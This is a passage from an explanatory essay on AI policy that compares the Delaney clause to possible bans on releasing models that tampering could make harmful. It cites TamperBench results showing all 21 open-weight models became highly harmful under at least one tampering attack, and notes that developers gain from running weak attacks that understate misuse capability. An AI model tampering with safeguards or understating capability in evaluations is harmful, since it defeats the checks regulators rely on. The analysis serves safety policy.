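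A similar rule for AI would forbid the release of any model that tampering could make harmful. It would probably ban almost every capable open-weight model, since all 21 models in *TamperBench* became highly harmful under at least one attack. The case for such a rule is strongest when the tampered model could help someone cause mass casualties and the developer wants to publish the weights. Attackers could then repeat the test, and the developer couldn't withdraw the model afterwards. Banning a hosted model would ignore that users can't tamper with it, much as the Delaney clause ignores the dose.

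Developers have generally responded to hazard results with safeguards instead of bans. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as having High biological capability, although it thought further laboratory studies might change that judgement. Anthropic released one set of weights as two products, one for the public and one with looser safeguards for vetted users. This is more like requiring a prescription for a medicine than banning it. The approach depends on the safeguards working, which the helpful-only score doesn't measure.

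Any rule based on the result of an extreme test gives the developer a reason to test less thoroughly. Under the Delaney clause, a company could avoid finding tumours by not running high-dose studies, so regulators specify which studies it must submit. An AI developer similarly benefits from a weak tampering attack, because it produces a lower estimate of the model's maximum capability for misuse. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators for most new models, but a company may go without them if it looks for qualified ones and can't find any.
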